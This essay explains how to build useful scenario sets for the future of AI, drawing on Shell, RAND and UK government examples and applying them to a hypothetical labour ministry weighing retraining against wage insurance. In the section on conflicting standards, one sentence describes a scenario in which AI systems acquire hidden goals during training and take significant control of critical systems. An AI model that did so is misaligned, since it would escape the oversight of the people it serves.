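# How to build useful scenarios for the future of AI

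## What is a scenario, and what is a set of them for?

A scenario is a reasoned account of how the present could lead to a particular future, which need not be the most likely one. American military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell took them up around 1970. Governments and firms now use them to make decisions whose results depend on a future nobody can predict with confidence. They usually write a few and consider them together as a scenario set. Forecasting groups and academics have since published detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, and officials have to choose policies now that would turn out well in some of them and badly in others.

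*Imagination*, a textbook chapter on foresight, defines a scenario as an account of a possible future state of affairs together with the paths of development leading there. "By 2032 software does most clerical work" describes only the end state. It becomes a scenario once the writer explains which systems came first, why employers trusted them, what happened to the staff and why nobody stopped the process.

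An invented example helps to distinguish scenarios from similar concepts. In 2027, a labour ministry has to decide what to do for the country's office workers (payroll clerks, claims handlers, junior accountants) until 2032. It can pay for retraining now. It can set up wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. Or it can keep the money and wait for better evidence.

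The ministry's statisticians could make a trend projection by extending the last ten years of clerical employment to 2032, without any view about why the trend should continue. They could also forecast a 30% chance that office employment will fall by a fifth. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so events can count against it. The minister might give a speech presenting a vision, a future somebody wants, in which machines do the paperwork and everyone works a four-day week. A scenario has to explain how its future comes about, but its writer need not expect or want that future.

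### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) counts predictions as scenarios if they come with sensitivity testing (varying the inputs to see how much the result changes). It includes them because many practitioners use the word that way, though it acknowledges that early writers on scenarios would have objected. It classifies scenarios by the question the user wants to answer. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a chosen target.

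AI 2027, published in 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is the best-known predictive scenario. It makes many claims that could turn out false, and its authors later graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure raised to roughly 75% in July on preliminary data. The scenario's dates were close to a forecast, but its authors never offered the plot as one. Eli Lifland explained in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as one that detailed can be, and that its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

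Intelligence Rising is an exploratory role-play in which people act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances. It grew out of a survey of methods, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024). The survey argues that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that some tools reduce surprise by widening the range of futures people have thought about. Because the role-play is meant to widen that range, whether events later followed a session is a poor measure of its value.

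AI 2040: Plan A, also from the AI Futures Project, is a normative scenario. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the plan would use global regulation to delay superintelligence (AI that outdoes people in every field) from 2030 to 2040, open AI training and data centres to scientists and inspectors, and tax the proceeds of automation to pay a yearly sum to people who lose their jobs. The AI Futures Project does not expect this to happen by itself. Writers of normative scenarios often fix the target and work back to the present, which van Notten and colleagues (2003) call backcasting. Readers can assess Plan A by checking whether its steps would achieve its target.

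The ministry mostly needs exploratory scenarios. FoAM's *scenario methods*, a guide that summarises the same classification, divides these into external and strategic ones. External scenarios cover what the ministry cannot control, such as how good AI gets at handling an insurance claim. Strategic scenarios follow what happens if the ministry picks a given option. It makes sense to write the external ones first, because otherwise officials who favour retraining will tend to imagine a world in which retraining works.

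### Kahn at RAND, Wack at Shell

Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios* traces the first scenarios to the group around Herman Kahn in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military. Kahn wrote about the future as if somebody living in it were telling the story. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and applied the method to society and public policy, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*.

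Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's approach and wondered whether a business could use it. His account in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) mostly describes things that did not work at first. He began with the two obvious uncertainties about the French market, which were whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise its oil regime. Two outcomes for each produced four scenarios, but these gave managers only simplistic strategies that contradicted one another. Shell's planners then wrote four scenarios for the world oil market. Top management could not use these either, although they covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, meaning that all its parts could be true together.

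So Wack's team looked at each oil exporter's motives. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink relative to its output, which gave its government reason to stop expanding production and raise prices. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, which made oil in the ground a better investment than money in the bank. The team found no exporter with both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so none had a motive to provide the steadily growing supply that Shell's plans assumed.

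Much of what had looked uncertain was therefore close to settled. Wack calls these *predetermined elements*, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, anyone who sees heavy monsoon rain fall on the upper Ganges knows that high water will reach Rishikesh in two days and Benares several days later.

In September 1972 the team showed top management two families of scenarios. One contained a disruption of oil supply around 1975. The planners had designed the other, in which energy somehow stayed sufficient, to show what someone had to believe to keep drilling and building refineries as before. The most instructive scenario in this second family got management's attention because it needed three miracles. Exploration had to succeed in every oil province at once, though Shell's own staff gave each province only a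 30% chance. Producing countries had to run down their reserves to suit their customers. The world also had to get by with no spare capacity, which meant no wars in the region, no accidents and no unexpected peaks in demand.

Even then, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack saw this as his own failure. He had been trying to produce a good document, but now he aimed to change managers' mental model of the world, because managers consider only the options that make sense within that model. The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the date in the scenarios, but Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Shell's practice as never really having been about prediction. How much Shell's experience proves about the method is disputed.

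### Drivers and uncertainties

A driver is a factor that shapes how the future unfolds. Foresight4Food, a foresight network, separates drivers that decision makers cannot influence from those they can. The ministry, for example, cannot influence the pace of AI progress, but it can influence the rules for its own training grants.

Some external drivers are predetermined in Wack's sense. Everyone who will be 23 in 2032 is already 18 in 2027, so the ministry knows fairly well how many young people will be looking for a first office job. A critical uncertainty is a driver that matters greatly to the decision and whose course is unknown. One example is whether employers will let software close a case without a human signature, which matters a great deal to a payroll clerk. Whether the leading AI model of 2030 will come from an American or a Chinese company is also unknown, but it may not be a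 critical uncertainty because it may make no difference to the clerk.

Organisations handle ordinary uncertainty all the time. Wack pointed out that Shell's managers were used to risking $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry. They could draw on geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways of spreading the risk. Uncertainty is deep when such aids no longer help and people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes.

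### The same odds, twenty-two years apart

AI is in that condition now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, surveys a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They were asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), under a demanding definition that requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

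The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, an AI company will probably have systems in 2027 that are so good at research that it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using the systems. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

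Multiplying the panel's two median figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though medians do not strictly multiply. The AI Futures Project gives similar odds by the end of 2027 for a system it describes as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so a looser definition cannot explain the gap between the two dates. Part of the gap may exist because the panel answered in April and May, before the strongest new evidence came in November.

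That evidence is a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data. The report also surprised the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, the speed-up that the group now infers had a chance below 4% in its most aggressive model. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly moved. A ministry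 that had tied its budget to any one of these updates would have had to revise that budget within months.

Past accuracy gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a short record for judging a claim about 2047, and some recent evidence points the other way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's measurements implied.

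Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable detail, while the AI Futures Project relies most on a report from inside Anthropic. The two sides are therefore reasoning largely from different companies' records, and outsiders cannot inspect the Anthropic records, which moved the forecasts most. The labour ministry will not resolve their disagreement before its budget is due.

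Asking more experts would not help much either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in panel members' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each member's own uncertainty. Even if experts agreed on dates, they could still disagree about the consequences. Some specialists expect an economic transformation if AI automates its own research and others doubt it, which is partly why METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

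In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His practical advice holds whichever forecaster is right. A plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

### What the ministry would use a set for

A scenario set is analytically useful if it can change a belief or a decision, which a set that is merely interesting or frightening may not do. Wack's example of a set that fails has oil at either $20 or $40 a barrel in ten years, because every manager already knew the price might go either way. A set in which office jobs fall by either 5% or 25% would fail for the same reason. The ministry learns more by comparing a future in which firms keep their clerks and stop hiring juniors with one in which they dismiss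 experienced staff and have juniors supervise the software. Total job losses could be the same in both, but different people would need help.

Each of the ministry's options also depends on an unstated assumption. Retraining works only if the new occupations stay out of AI's reach long enough to repay the cost of the course. Wage insurance works only if displaced workers find some job, even a worse one, and waiting works only if the warning comes early enough to act on. A set of scenarios can expose these assumptions by including futures in which they fail, much as Shell's managers learned from the three miracles what their expansion plans required.

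Once officials can see the assumptions, they can test each option in each scenario to find where it does badly. (People disagree about whether officials should also give each scenario a probability.) Testing sometimes turns up an option that was not on the list. For example, the ministry might build the payment system for wage insurance in 2027 but leave it switched off, which costs little and removes most of the delay if things move fast. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes a passage in which Wack ranks discovering new options as more valuable in the long run than protecting against risk.

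A set of scenarios also helps people who disagree about the future agree on what evidence would matter. Suppose the ministry's chief economist sides with the expert panel and her deputy with the AI Futures Project. Neither will persuade the other about 2032, but in 2027 they can still agree on which signposts to watch, meaning observable events or measures that would favour one scenario over another. These might include the number of advertisements for junior office posts and the share of insurance claims closed without a human signature. They can also write down, before the data arrive, what figures would make either of them change the plan.

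## What do best-case, worst-case and business-as-usual stories miss, and what standards follow?

The ministry's officials need scenarios before they can choose signposts to distinguish between them. Without guidance, they will probably write three. In the best one, software takes over the dull paperwork and clerks move up into more interesting jobs. In the worst, half the country's office jobs are gone by 2032. In the middle one, clerical employment keeps shrinking slowly, as it has for a decade.

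The default set of scenarios is a best case, a worst case and a business-as-usual case. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, describes best, middle and worst cases as the usual set. In lecture slides, Svítek, Kosheleva and colleagues call a similar set common practice for anyone deciding about a plant or an investment. Critics make four complaints about this approach, some stronger than others.

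### Outcomes without causes

The ministry's worst case leaves open why the jobs disappeared. Software might have become so good and cheap that employers no longer needed the staff. Or investors might have lost faith in AI, the markets might have crashed, and firms might have cut clerks they would rather have kept. Office employment in 2032 could be identical in both futures. But many of the jobs lost in a crash come back when the economy recovers, so a two-year course that turns accountants into electricians would be a poor use of money. If software replaced the staff, the same course might be the best option.

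*Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly* (Ramirez, Lang and Peterson, 2021), a tongue-in-cheek guide, includes a version of this mistake. Forecasters who doubt their precision issue high, medium and low forecasts and call them scenarios, although all three are runs of one model with a parameter changed. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) summarizes Wack's articles and gives his rule that scenarios should describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world".

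A range based on one story gives little protection if the story is wrong. Wack reproduces a 1978 forecast of world oil demand by a major oil company that was well respected and spent more than most on studying the future. The forecast gave a range, but actual demand in 1984 was far outside it.

Ministers care whether a future is good or bad, and officials can rank their scenarios after writing them, but starting with the ranking causes problems. Ranking also fails when a future is good for some people and bad for others. In the Transformation Economy, one of five scenarios for British policymakers in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI brings large advances in health and productivity but displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers, and most of the profits go abroad. A health ministry might call this the best case and a labour ministry the worst.

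### The story in the middle

Readers given best-case, worst-case and business-as-usual stories tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. Stratfor's *Scenario planning and strategic forecasting* (2015) warns that people given three scenarios will pick the most moderate one and forget the other two. Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, gives the same warning in *The Art of the Long View*. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, Wack saw managers do this when three scenarios lay along a single dimension. When they had one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario, they split the difference.

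All of this rests on practitioners' experience, not experiments, but it is easy to believe, partly because scenario writers often encourage readers to see the middle case as the most likely. Svítek and colleagues call theirs the "most realistic" one. OTexts, by contrast, notes that each scenario may have a low probability, which would include the middle one.

The middle is sometimes a reasonable guess, but it is a bad one when opinion has split into two camps, as it has about AI. A ministry that takes the midpoint between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the expert panel plans for about 2039, which is neither group's central estimate.

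Practitioners disagree about how to fix this problem. Stratfor recommends four scenarios. Wack set a maximum of four but considered three ideal, with one based on what managers already think and two that describe different worlds. His preference for three suggests that the number of scenarios matters less than whether they sit on one scale. Adding more scenarios does not by itself stop readers from looking for a middle one. The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios under three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, so readers can still find a middle.

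### One label, opposite policies

*The future of AI*, a July 2025 report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits, with two possible endings. In one, an enormous training run yields only modest gains, investors pull out, and cheap open models (ones anybody can download and modify) spread the benefits widely while people have time to adapt. In the other, hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful open model, and ransomware cripples shops, logistics networks and town halls. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models.

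A government would support open models if it expected the first ending and restrict them if it expected the second. It couldn't choose between these policies from the label "AI progress slows down" alone. The label also doesn't fit the second ending very well, since that ending begins with the enormous training run succeeding.

The Government Office for Science distinguishes two such futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. AI progress slows after 2028 in both, and both score 1 out of 5 for capability, so an official who watched only the pace of progress could not tell them apart. In Slow Burn, firms give AI limited access and autonomy, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors. In Open Frontier, cheap open models spread much further, displacement is considerable and security measures struggle to contain the harm. Progress slows in Slow Burn because of limits on computing power, data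 and model design, and in Open Frontier because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply chain.

The ministry's own worst case has the same defect. If half the office jobs disappear while shops, care homes and warehouses are hiring, wage insurance works as intended. But if nobody is hiring, it pays out almost nothing, and the ministry needs income support that it has not planned.

Any label covers a range of futures, so this complaint could apply to every scenario. It becomes serious when two versions of the same story would lead the ministry to choose different options. Officials should then split the story in two. If both versions would lead to the same choice, they can leave the story as it is.

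### What "business as usual" assumes

"Business as usual" can mean that conditions stay as they are, that trends continue, or that governments keep their present policies. These assumptions implied similar outcomes for clerical employment over the last decade, so nobody had to choose between them, but they imply very different outcomes for AI.

The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete about half the time. In March 2024, these were tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. By February 2026, they were tasks that take 12 hours. The office warns that such figures do not directly measure messier kinds of work. Still, in its scenarios where progress simply continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Anyone who writes a scenario in which little changes has to explain why the trend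 stopped.

The Centre for Future Generations goes further, claiming that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" for AI. It reasons that even widespread use of existing systems could change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions. This shows that a scenario in which AI changes little needs an explanation, but it doesn't rule out such a scenario, because the changes depend on how widely people adopt the technology. The think tank's own Plateau scenario assumes that businesses take years to fit AI into complex processes.

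The Government Office for Science built a similar judgement into its scales. The lowest score for capability still means systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026, and the lowest score for adoption still means widespread use. So even in Slow Burn, the mildest of the five scenarios for jobs, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Accountancy is among the sectors that lose the most work, and displaced staff often accept large pay cuts to change careers. Economists might barely notice this future because AI adds little to growth, but the labour ministry would notice the disruption to jobs.

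That choice leaves the set without a scenario in which AI stays at its 2026 level. A department whose plan works only in that case will see the plan fail in every scenario, without learning how much it depended on the assumption. Given how fast the systems have been improving, this gap is probably worth accepting, as long as somebody states the assumption.

### The argument over RCP8.5

Climate researchers have already argued over the label "business as usual". RCP8.5 is a pathway of greenhouse gas emissions that they feed into climate models. It began as a high-emissions scenario, and scientific and popular writers described it as business as usual (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on it. The label suggested that the pathway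 was the likely result if society made no concerted effort to cut emissions, yet it assumed a dramatic expansion in coal use, which several researchers had criticised.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected the same day. A month earlier, Hausfather had argued that business-as-usual burning of fossil fuels would probably cause about 3°C of warming, instead of the usual range of 3–5°C, and a newspaper opinion piece had relied heavily on that argument to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts. The choice of baseline affects how urgent a policy looks, so disputes about what to call "business as usual" quickly become political.

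Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy offered a more technical defence in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that the pathway's cumulative CO2 emissions were within 1% of the historical total, and that it was also the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that two lower pathways fitted emissions from fossil fuels better. In their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy maintained that total past and anticipated CO2 emissions to 2050 agreed more closely with RCP8.5 than with any other pathway of its generation.

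The two sides were partly measuring different things. One counted emissions from fossil fuels and the other counted all CO2, which includes emissions from clearing land. The defence was also strongest up to 2050, but a pathway can fit well until then and still assume too much coal afterwards. Anyone who uses "business as usual" therefore has to say which quantity they mean, over what period and under which policies.

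The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought that doing so was "not very substantive". That may be right for modellers, who know what went into each pathway, but it seems less right for officials who see only the name. The case also qualifies the complaint about middle stories, because people took the highest pathway for the forecast, apparently more because of its name than its position.

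### When three quick stories are enough

The three default stories have real uses. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs a water level, whichever storm causes it. Similarly, the ministry needs the largest plausible number of claims to set its reserve for wage insurance, and a worst case can supply that without a detailed history. Defenders of RCP8.5 valued it for much the same reason, as a tool for quantifying physical climate risk. A worst case is also the natural place to start a contingency plan.

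Worst cases tend to be too mild. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* notes that most companies do not plan even for the kind of turmoil they have seen over the past decade. A worst case for the ministry should be at least as bad as the worst thing that has happened to its labour market within living memory.

A baseline is useful too, because the ministry can say what retraining would achieve only by comparing futures with and without it. Wack wanted a baseline for a more psychological reason. He called it the surprise-free scenario and admitted that it rarely comes to pass, but he thought that if every scenario looked unfamiliar, managers would feel threatened and reject the whole exercise. At least one should therefore contain the future they already expected. Shell's planners took theirs almost unchanged from the company's old planning system. Including it also let them show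 managers how fragile it was.

The last defence of these three stories is that they are quick to write. Stratfor estimates that a full scenario project takes three or four months, and the ministry's budget may be due in six weeks. Ramirez and colleagues compare scenarios made in an afternoon to junk food. They argue that people need time to talk to those who disagree with them and to change how they see a problem. Wack says, however, that although Shell's rough first scenarios were no use for planning, his team could not have developed the later ones without them.

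Best-case, worst-case and business-as-usual stories work as a first draft, or when the decision depends on how large an effect might be. They fail when the ministry has to choose between retraining and wage insurance, because that choice depends on why the jobs disappeared and what other work people can do.

### Eight standards

Scenarios need to be checked as a set as well as individually, because they can all share the same assumption. Shell's first four oil-market scenarios were each consistent but of no use to managers. One was surprise-free. In another, producing countries tripled their tax take; in a third, economic growth halved; and in the last, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. All four assumed that producers would raise their take at a renegotiation due in 1975. A reader who checked the scenarios one at a time would not have noticed that this assumption never varied.

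Some standards therefore apply to each scenario and others only to the set.

| Standard | Question to ask | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|
| **For each scenario** | | |
| Plausibility | Could this happen, given what is known? | Has any insurer let software close claims without a human signature? |
| Internal consistency | Can all the parts be true together? | Firms cannot stop hiring juniors and also rely on new juniors to supervise the software. |
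| Causal depth | Does the scenario explain why each development follows from earlier ones? | What persuaded employers to trust the software, and who could have stopped them? |
| Clear narrative | Can a busy reader follow it and retell it? | The minister can explain it to the cabinet without notes. |
| **For the set** | | |
| Distinct causes | Do different forces drive the scenarios? | Software removes the jobs in one, and a financial crash removes them in another. |
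| Challenge to assumptions | Does at least one scenario break something the current plan relies on? | Displaced clerks find no other work, so wage insurance pays almost nobody. |
| Relevance to a decision | Could the scenarios change which option looks best? | Retraining does well in one and badly in another. |
| Openness about method | Can an outsider see what the authors assumed and left out? | The officials publish the drivers they rejected, with reasons. |

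The standards for a set of scenarios address the problems with the usual best-case, worst-case and business-as-usual stories. When scenarios have distinct causes, they don't differ only in degree, so it is harder for readers to place them on a scale and look for a middle one. Testing for relevance shows when one label covers two different policies, and the challenge standard ensures that the expected future is questioned. Openness would have shortened the argument over RCP8.5.

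Published lists of criteria partly overlap with this one. *Scenario building* (Durance and Godet, 2010) lists relevance, coherence, likelihood, importance and transparency. *A review of scenario planning* (Amer, Daim and Jetter, 2013) compares the criteria of several authors, among which plausibility and consistency are especially common. The clearest disagreement is over likelihood. Ramirez and colleagues think probabilities cannot be used at all in the radically uncertain situations for which people write scenarios. Both sides can accept plausibility, which is a weaker requirement.

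Wack judged a set of scenarios by whether it left out anything important and whether it led managers to act differently. The second test is a strict form of relevance. The first is hard to apply in advance because nobody can list what they have failed to imagine. Openness partly makes up for this because it lets outsiders look for what is missing.

The Government Office for Science says in its published principles that scenarios should rest on research, stretch policymakers' thinking and leave out any intervention by the UK government. It also wants them to balance risks and opportunities, and it added a scenario called Augmented Growth partly for that reason. Balance is not in the table because aiming for balance means sorting futures by how good they are, which is the original problem with the default three. It still has some value, because a set with only disasters would never test whether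 a government was ready to take advantage of good news.

### Where the standards conflict

Challenge and plausibility conflict most often. People tend to find a story plausible when it resembles what they already expect, so a scenario written to upset their expectations is likely to seem less so. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, AI systems have picked up hidden goals during training and by 2030 have significant control over critical systems. Some officials will call that science fiction. Stratfor's advice to welcome a few outlandish ideas, but move on once people start talking about green men from Mars, does not help much with Take-Off.

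Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, suggest a firmer test, which is whether there is evidence that a development could occur, such as a similar case in the past or elsewhere today. An official who finds it absurd that employers would stop hiring juniors for five years can check whether any industry has done so. This test works less well for developments without a precedent, which may include some of the important ones in AI. For those, officials have to examine the proposed causes one at a time and say which step they find impossible. If they cannot name one, they are probably objecting to the scenario because it is strange.

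Making scenarios consistent can also make them less challenging, because writers who remove combinations that don't seem to fit together may remove a real possibility. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, because people trust reliable systems and can use them for more tasks. It acknowledges that laws, costs or habits could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. That future matters to the ministry because it could otherwise spend heavily on retraining clerks whose employers then decide to keep them. Officials should remove a combination only when they can explain why it cannot happen.

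Leaving the government's own policy out of a scenario lets the ministry test several options against the same future. But a scenario in which millions of office workers lose their jobs and the government does nothing for three years is hard to believe. The ministry can write the scenario without its own policies, explain that it left them out for testing, and add its likely responses when it compares the options. The scenario should include the reactions of other actors, such as unions and foreign governments, from the start.

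Ramirez and colleagues warn that too many graphs, tables and comparisons will confuse a scenario set's intended users, but outsiders need to see the method to check it. Scenario writers can mostly solve this problem by putting the story in the main text and the workings in an annex.

It is harder to make shared scenarios relevant. Ramirez and colleagues say that generic scenarios published for "anyone" are relevant to no one until somebody reworks them. The Government Office for Science made its set broad so that every department could start from the same futures, and it asks departments to work out the details for their own areas. A labour ministry short of time could reasonably borrow Slow Burn as a starting point. The ministry would learn that displaced workers often take large pay cuts, but it would still have to estimate how many clerks would take such cuts and how much pay they would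 lose, because the cost of wage insurance depends on both.

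## How are hidden assumptions found and challenged?

A good set of scenarios should include at least one in which something the current plan assumes is false. The labour ministry's officials can write that scenario only if they know what their plan assumes, and they probably know only some of it. The plan assumes, for example, that clerks who lose their jobs will find other office work. That has been true for as long as the officials have worked there, so nobody ever made a decision about it and the budget paper doesn't mention it.

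In *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, Lang and Ramírez (2024) call a set of unexamined assumptions about the future a ghost scenario. One of their examples is the British railway. In July 2022 the air temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time on record, rails heated to about 62°C and bent, and operators cancelled many trains. Engineers had designed the track for a cooler climate, so the whole network depended on summers staying mild, even if nobody had explicitly predicted that they would.

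Ordinary planning exercises tend to leave the ghost scenario unchallenged. Lang and Ramírez point out that people who map an organisation's stakeholders usually rank them by power now and in one expected future. The ministry's map for 2027 would feature unions and insurers prominently, but might omit a software supplier that handles most of the country's claims by 2030.

### Fazer's 15 assumptions

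*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, winter 2026) describes a method for finding and challenging a ghost scenario within a few months. Planners interview the people who will use the scenarios, or read their strategy papers and board minutes, and list the assumptions these people share. The planners and users then choose a few of these assumptions together. The planners research what could make each one fail and build scenarios in which it does.

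Fazer, a Finnish company that makes chocolate, bread and breakfast foods, first asked questions such as what would happen if sales volumes fell by a tenth or more. These questions described bad outcomes without causes, and the planners learned too little from them about the world around the company. So they interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that everyone agreed the business held, many about raw materials. They and the management team chose three or four to focus on, although a two-day workshop of 20 senior staff in March 2024 worked on eight. A month later they had about six futures, and they dropped a few that were too similar to the others or too far from the core assumptions.

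In one of the resulting scenarios, measures against climate change fail or prove insufficient, and the crops Fazer buys suffer badly. Fazer's team had mostly thought of the climate as a reason to cut emissions, but now managers had to consider what the company would do if climate change harmed its supplies.

The article's other case, Unum Limited, is closer to the ministry's problem. Unum sells income protection and other employee benefits in Britain, so it depends on how many people have jobs. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting employment. For a workshop in February 2025, the strategy team wrote pairs of opposing cards. One pair might contrast AI creating high-skilled jobs with AI displacing workers widely. Groups had to map a plausible sequence of events from their cards to 2040, ten years beyond the company's plan. The final set contained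 the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed in how AI affected demand for workers and how far the government intervened.

The ministry could use those cards almost unchanged. With them, a sceptical official has to work out how widespread displacement could happen, which is more useful than arguing over whether it will.

### Help from language models

Both companies used large language models. Unum's team asked a model for arguments on each side of an assumption, with links to the sources, and then read the sources. At Fazer, planners gave a model the workshop's descriptions of 200 to 300 words and asked it to make them more captivating and to give a second opinion, including reasons why the future described might not be plausible. Outside experts reviewed the results. Unum turned its finished stories into three-minute videos. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models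 cut the time needed for the narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum.

The assumptions themselves came from people. That is probably the right division of labour, because a model learns largely from what others have already written. An official can use it to find a well-known objection she has missed, but it seems less likely to reveal something a whole profession takes for granted. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating models as partners for brainstorming and not as authorities, so somebody has to be able to judge the output. This may be harder in a ministry. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* reports on a 2025 survey of 167 foresight experts, in which 93% of private-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in such work, compared with 53% of those in the public sector.

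### What two companies can prove

The Fazer and Unum cases show that a company can get from a list of assumptions to a usable set of scenarios in two or three months, but not that the scenarios improved any decision. One of the article's authors works at Fazer, another works at Unum, and the other two direct Oxford programmes connected with the method. The authors estimated the time savings themselves and report no comparison with a company that planned in some other way. They say Fazer's managers questioned parts of the strategy they had taken for granted, but they don't name a decision that changed.

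They also argue that strategic failure is highly correlated with wrong assumptions among senior managers. This is weaker support than it sounds, because anyone who studies a failed company can find a wrong assumption in hindsight, and successful companies presumably make some too.

A more basic weakness of the method is that it finds assumptions by interviewing managers, and an assumption that every manager can name is not very well hidden. The same managers also help choose which assumptions to challenge, and they may leave out one that would embarrass them.

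### Assumptions that carry the plan

An older method starts from the written plan instead of from what managers say they believe. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure that RAND developed for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look as far as 30 years ahead. It defines an assumption as an assertion about a characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if, were it false, the organisation would have to change its plans significantly. Dewar later called these important assumptions "load-bearing".

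The Army's draft concept for future warfare assumed that American troops would fight alongside other nations' forces. This mattered a great deal to the Army, but the concept did not depend on it, because troops fighting alone would have operated in the same way. The concept did depend on an unstated assumption that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective, and it was in serious trouble if they were not. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the concept, 15 explicit and eight unstated. Of the nine they print as examples, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

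To find unstated assumptions, they recommend looking for places where the planners made a real choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since no army would plan for bad ones. An army that decides to stress attack over defence must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. The ministry's promise to "support affected workers" also reveals little, but its decision to pay for two-year courses in accounting software depends on employers still wanting that skill in two years. If a plan relies on something and nobody has written down what to do without it, that is also evidence of an unstated assumption.

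Some assumptions stay unstated because they are awkward. The Army's planners had not written down their assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. A labour ministry might similarly avoid asking whether its job centres are the right places to retrain accountants.

Planners next ask which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. They have to set that period first, because any assumption can fail given enough time. Dewar and colleagues warn that people often underestimate how quickly change can occur, which is different from how quickly it will occur.

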